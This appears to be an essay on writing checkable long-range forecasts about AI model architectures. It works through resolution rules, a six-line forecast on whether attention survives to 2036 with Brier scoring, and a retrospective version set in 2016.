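No set of rules can anticipate every design of 2036, so somebody will have to interpret them. Forecasters tend to grade themselves generously, and loose wording makes this easy. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions from the year before. One was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard". The report scored this as correct because Kimi K3 had reached first place on a web development ranking in July, though it noted that this wasn't an overall lead. The grade is defensible because the prediction required only one leaderboard, but a reader in 2025 might well have expected more. The report explains its grades, so anyone who disagrees can regrade the prediction.

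Prediction markets often let one person decide the outcome, as the market on the best multimodal model of 2027 does. In the Manifold market on whether transformers would still lead by 2026, the judge can count a new design as a successor only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. This is a good rule because it works for designs that nobody has thought of yet, although two judges could apply it differently. If a case is too close to call, the market resolves in favor of the transformer.

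Detailed rules can also produce odd results. Under the rules of the Manifold question *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a model that adds something like a mixture of experts wouldn't qualify as a new architecture, but one that generates text by diffusion would. The network inside a diffusion model is often a transformer, so a model could qualify without any new type of layer.

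*AI Forecasting Infrastructure* describes one group's attempt to build shared tools for these problems: a dictionary that fixes the meaning of AI terms, a council of researchers who would settle disputed questions, and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution rules. A forecast can cite a dated entry in such a dictionary, so that "attention" keeps its 2026 meaning even if people later use the word differently. Over ten years, a council may dissolve or its members may lose interest, so an author should name three judges with different views about the outcome and a replacement for each, and let the majority decide.

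### Turning "transformers will be obsolete" into six lines

The claim "transformers will be obsolete" has no date, probability or test, and "obsolete" is as ambiguous as "replaced". To make the claim checkable, forecasters need to agree on definitions before adding numbers.

The sample is the ten open-weight models released in the previous 24 months that score highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with no more than two from one developer. That limit keeps a single company from deciding the result. The index's web page changes whenever someone adds a model, so the author should save a dated copy on 31 December 2026 and apply the same rule on 31 December 2036. If the index no longer exists by then, the judges choose another broad comparison of language models.

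Tan and colleagues' comparison of 22 September gives a rough idea of the starting point. It includes three Qwen models, and dropping one of them leaves ten models in total. All ten use some attention, and four are hybrids with three linear-attention layers for each attention layer. Averaged over the ten models, linear-attention layers therefore make up about 30 per cent of the sequence layers (the layers that move information between positions).

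"Attention" needs a definition because the boundary between it and other designs is unclear. *HySparse* (2026) notes that sliding windows can be as small as 128 tokens. Fichtl and colleagues describe Griffin and Samba, two families of models that combine these windows with recurrent layers and have no layer that looks back over the whole text. Few people would take a 128-token window as proof that the transformer had survived. In the statement below, a layer counts as attention if it scores separately stored entries, each for a single token or a compressed group of tokens, and can reach back to the beginning of the text. A sliding-window layer therefore doesn't count, but a model that uses one passes if it also has full or sparse attention.

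All the numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates of what will happen. "The ten" means the sample on 31 December 2036.

| Type | Statement | Figure | Resolution rule | Early sign to check on 31 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unconditional | At least six of the ten use attention in at least one layer. | 72% | Published configuration files. False if fewer than ten models qualify. | At least eight of that year's ten still use attention. |
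| 2. Conditional | Full attention over the whole text makes up less than 10% of the ten's sequence layers, on average. | 70% if at least five of the ten leading models of December 2034 accept 10 million tokens; otherwise 45% | Layer counts from the files. Developers' stated limits settle the condition. | At least two of that year's ten accept 10 million tokens. |
| 3. Direction | The average share of linear-attention and state-space layers is at least ten points higher than in December 2026. | 65% | The same layer count on both dates. | The share has risen by at least three points. |
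| 4. Possibility | At least one of the ten has no attention layer. | At least 25% | Published configuration files. | An attention-free model with over 100 billion parameters scores within 10% of the tenth-ranked model. |
| 5. Exclusion | No claim either way about closed models. | None | Never scored. | If two leading closed laboratories publish their layer designs, the author adds lines about them. |
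| 6. Exclusion | No claim either way about what models will be able to do. | None | Never scored. | If large controlled tests show that architecture alone changes capability, the author adds a line about it. |

Line 1 has no condition, so its probability has to cover the risk that developers stop publishing strong models. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they continue, and then an 80 per cent chance that at least six of the ten models still use attention, line 1's probability is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Lines 2 to 4 are void if fewer than ten models qualify. The forecaster also gives the condition in line 2 its own probability, say 50 per cent.

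The probabilities in the different lines have to be consistent with each other. If developers keep publishing, line 1 leaves a 20 per cent chance that five or more of the ten models have no attention. Line 4 needs only one model without attention, so line 1 implies that its probability is at least 20 per cent. A floor of 10 per cent in line 4 would be true but needlessly low.

Someone who believes that transformers will be obsolete should give line 1 perhaps 10 per cent instead of 72. If they won't go that low, they don't believe the claim. They may have meant only that layers needing less compute will do most of the processing, which is closer to lines 2 and 3.

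The early signs are useful only if the author decides beforehand how much they should matter. Take line 4, with 25 per cent as the starting estimate. Suppose a strong attention-free model has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2029 if line 4 is going to come true, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If such a model appears, the estimate should rise to

(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 67 per cent.

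If none appears, the probability should fall to about 13 per cent. The author should publish the new figure in 2029 next to the old one, so that readers can score both in 2036. Otherwise a late correction could hide a poor ten-year forecast.

Two possible outcomes show how the scoring would work. Suppose first that little changes by 2036. Attention survives, few models accept 10 million tokens, full attention keeps its share and linear layers don't gain. The author's average Brier score over lines 1 to 3 and the condition is 0.24, while the "nothing changes" baseline scores a perfect 0. Now suppose that attention survives, the condition is met and full attention falls below 10 per cent, but linear layers gain less than ten points because models adopt sparse attention instead. The author then averages 0.21 and the baseline 0.50. The author's score is similar in both cases, but it is worse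 than the baseline's in the first and much better in the second because the baseline's score depends on how much changes.

### What a careful forecaster could have written in 2016

Nobody can test the 2036 statement yet, but we can apply the same method to December 2016 and see what statement it would have produced for 2026.

A forecaster then had good reason to expect recurrent networks to last. That autumn, Google had started moving its translation service to a system with eight LSTM layers to process the source sentence and eight to generate the translation. In Google's tests, the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the older phrase-based one. Training it on one language pair took about six days on 96 graphics chips.

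Attention was a well-known addition to such systems. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced it for translation in 2014, so that the network could use individual source words while producing the translation. Google's system had 16 recurrent layers and one attention component, so attention made up about 6 per cent of the components that moved information between positions.

Some work also suggested that recurrence might not be necessary. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues published a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another using attention and small feed-forward networks, with no recurrent layers. Researchers at DeepMind had built a translation system from convolutions, partly because convolutions can process all positions at once. Mixtures of experts dated back to 1991, and in November 2016 Noam Shazeer and colleagues submitted a conference paper describing models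 with thousands of experts between LSTM layers.

The table shows statements someone could have written from these papers. The figures are again illustrative, and the results use the ten models from September 2026. A "recurrent" layer carries information in a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token.

| Type | Line for December 2026 | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | In at least six of the ten best published language models, most sequence layers are recurrent. | 60% | Failed (four of ten) |
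| Conditional | Most of the ten can process all positions at once in training. | 65% if they train on 100 times as much text as Google's system; otherwise 40% | Condition met, forecast held |
| Direction | Attention's share of sequence layers is at least ten points above 6%. | 60% | Held (about 70%) |
| Possibility | At least one of the ten has no recurrent layer. | At least 10% | Happened (six of ten) |
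| Possibility | At least one of the ten uses a mixture of experts. | At least 15% | Happened |
| Exclusion | No claim about designs that nobody has published yet. | None | Not scored |

The unconditional prediction failed, but by less than the usual account of the transformer's rise would suggest. None of the ten models uses LSTMs, but four consist mostly of linear-attention layers, which count as recurrent under the definition. If a forecaster had written "recurrent networks will still lead" without defining "recurrent networks", it would be unclear whether Qwen3.8 supported the prediction.

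An early check, at the end of 2019, would have helped with this line. Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 had by then overtaken recurrent models on most language tests, so a forecaster would have cut the 60 per cent sharply. But the forecaster would still have had no reason to expect recurrent layers to return in another form. Attention's share in the leading models had risen from 6 per cent to close to 100 per cent, and anyone who extended that trend would have missed the later fall to 70 per cent.

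The exclusion covered the most important event of the decade, the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues published six months after the forecast date. No line in the table mentions a network built entirely from attention and feed-forward layers. The line about models without recurrence allowed for one, and the line about parallel training described the property that would make it attractive. A company that read the statement in 2016 would have known to watch for designs that train in parallel, but not which one to build.

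The three lines with exact probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent. This score isn't evidence of skill, because the person who wrote the lines already knew the result, and hindsight affected the choice of topics even more than the percentages. In October 2016 DeepMind published a network that learned to read from and write to a separate memory, and it attracted at least as much attention as Parikh's model. A careful forecaster could easily have given such memories a 50 per cent chance of becoming standard by 2026. None of the ten models has such a memory, so including that forecast would have raised the average score to 0.22.

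The resolution rule would also have needed changing. In 2016 researchers compared translation systems in yearly contests, and nobody published an index of general-purpose language models. A rule based on those contests would by now select closed models whose layers outsiders can't count, so the judges would have had to choose a substitute. The judges of the 2036 statement may have to do the same.
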